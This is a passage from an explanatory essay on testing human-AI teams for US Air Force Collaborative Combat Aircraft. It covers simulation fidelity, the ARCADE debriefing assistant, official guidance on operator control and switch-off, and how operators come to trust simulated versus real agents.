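The Air Force ordered both CCA designs into production before Emerald Flag and aims for at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who is responsible for buying fighters, argues that "an 85% solution in the hands of a warfighter today" is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. Early use does reveal problems that no simulator contains.

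Congress's auditors at GAO partly agree with this. Their *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) recommends delivering a basic version first and improving it, but also starting with mature technologies. Eighteen of the 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's rapid development route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. The assessment does not review CCA separately.

For a human-AI team, the missing 15% matters most if it concerns the agent's behaviour. Pilots can get used to an aircraft with a short range, but if the software changes every few months, they have to relearn when to step in each time, and the Air Force would need to pay for that retraining as well as the updates.

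### Getting field data back into the simulator

A field trial is much more useful if its data improve the next simulation. The simplest way to use the data is to replace the simulator's assumptions with measurements. If the real link drops out for eight seconds at a time, the simulated link should too. The team can also rebuild a live failure in the simulator and have thirty new operators face it, to measure how operators tend to respond.

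GAO looked for a more ambitious version, a digital twin, which is a computer model kept up to date with data from the real system. Few of the programmes GAO asked had tested a physical prototype in operational conditions while it was connected to a twin or a similar chain of shared data.

Researchers can also study the questions people ask after a flight. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built ARCADE, an AI assistant that uses the mission plan and flight data to answer pilots' questions about a CCA's part in the mission. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the project, describes using it as questioning the drone's data as if the drone's pilot were in the room. The EOU received a prototype in July for testing. ARCADE grew out of research led by Hosea Siu, whose Hanabi experiment found that people disliked a capable partner they couldn't understand.

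The danger is that the tool gives a fluent but false explanation. Andrew Heier, who leads the project, says that it has the same problems as public language models, including invented answers, and that commercial models don't use pilots' language. A log can show that a drone turned left after losing a radar track, but it may not show that the loss caused the turn. Researchers can check that explanation by rerunning the flight in the simulator with the track restored. If the drone still turns left, the explanation was wrong.

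ARCADE is meant for debriefing and training, but a study team could also use the pilots' questions to improve the simulator. If most pilots ask why the drone fell behind after a turn, the simulated drone should fall behind in the same way, and the display should probably show why.

### What official guidance asks

American guidance covers the people as well as the software. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems, which Holland and colleagues quote, calls for mixing live and simulated elements, partly to reduce the risk in moving from testing an AI model to testing the whole system. A 2022 instruction on human systems integration, which they also cite, requires programmes to consider staffing, training and safety alongside equipment design, so a programme for the airport team would also have to consider the person who changes the batteries.

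For weapons that can select and engage targets, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. After a change to the system, testers must recheck that its safety features work. The U.S. Air Force says that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously. Its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a phased approach in which testers checked in simulated conditions that the aircraft obeyed operator commands before a live test.

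Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires that the relevant people understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and that designers build systems to make this possible. NATO's 2021 principles call for testing a system within well-defined uses throughout its life, and for the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Its revised AI strategy of 2024 also aims to create a testing network that all members can use.

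These principles and the American directive are useful for deciding what to test, but they set no pass marks, such as the share of an agent's errors an operator must catch or the maximum time for a takeover. The study team and the people accountable for the mission have to set those figures.

### Does simulation build the right trust?

Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, argued in July 2026 that operators will come to trust CCAs through simulations and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). Simulation is well suited to this because pilots can safely see the agent fail many times, and practice with failures made the trainees in Bahner's experiment check advice more thoroughly.

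An operator who trains in simulation learns to trust the simulated agent. Suppose that agent fails on one flight in 50 because the simulator has no dust or jamming, while the real agent fails on one in ten. After a hundred simulated flights, an operator who has seen two failures would expect about an 18% chance of at least one failure in the next ten flights, when the true chance with the real agent is 65%. More practice in the same simulator would make the operator more confident in the wrong estimate. The Patriot crews' training helped produce the same kind of misplaced trust.

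Holland and colleagues argue that current military simulations lack the fidelity to represent how human-AI teams work. If they are right, many simulations probably have this problem.

Real flights don't automatically correct the error. After about an hour aboard the X-62A in May 2024, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust its AI to decide whether to launch weapons. But an agent that fails once in 200 flights will usually get through an hour without failing, so one good flight is weak evidence of its reliability.

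How people rely on agents depends on more than experience. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will also take new doctrine and permissions. An operator who is unsure whether the rules allow them to take over from an agent may hesitate even after noticing its error.

A study team can find out which kind of trust operators developed in the simulator by repeating the prediction test used in training, this time with recordings of real flights. Operators watch each flight up to the point where a takeover would still help, then predict whether the agent will succeed. If they spotted seven of ten coming failures in the simulator but only three of ten in the recordings, they have learned to predict the simulated agent but not the real one, and should train on the recordings before directing a live aircraft.
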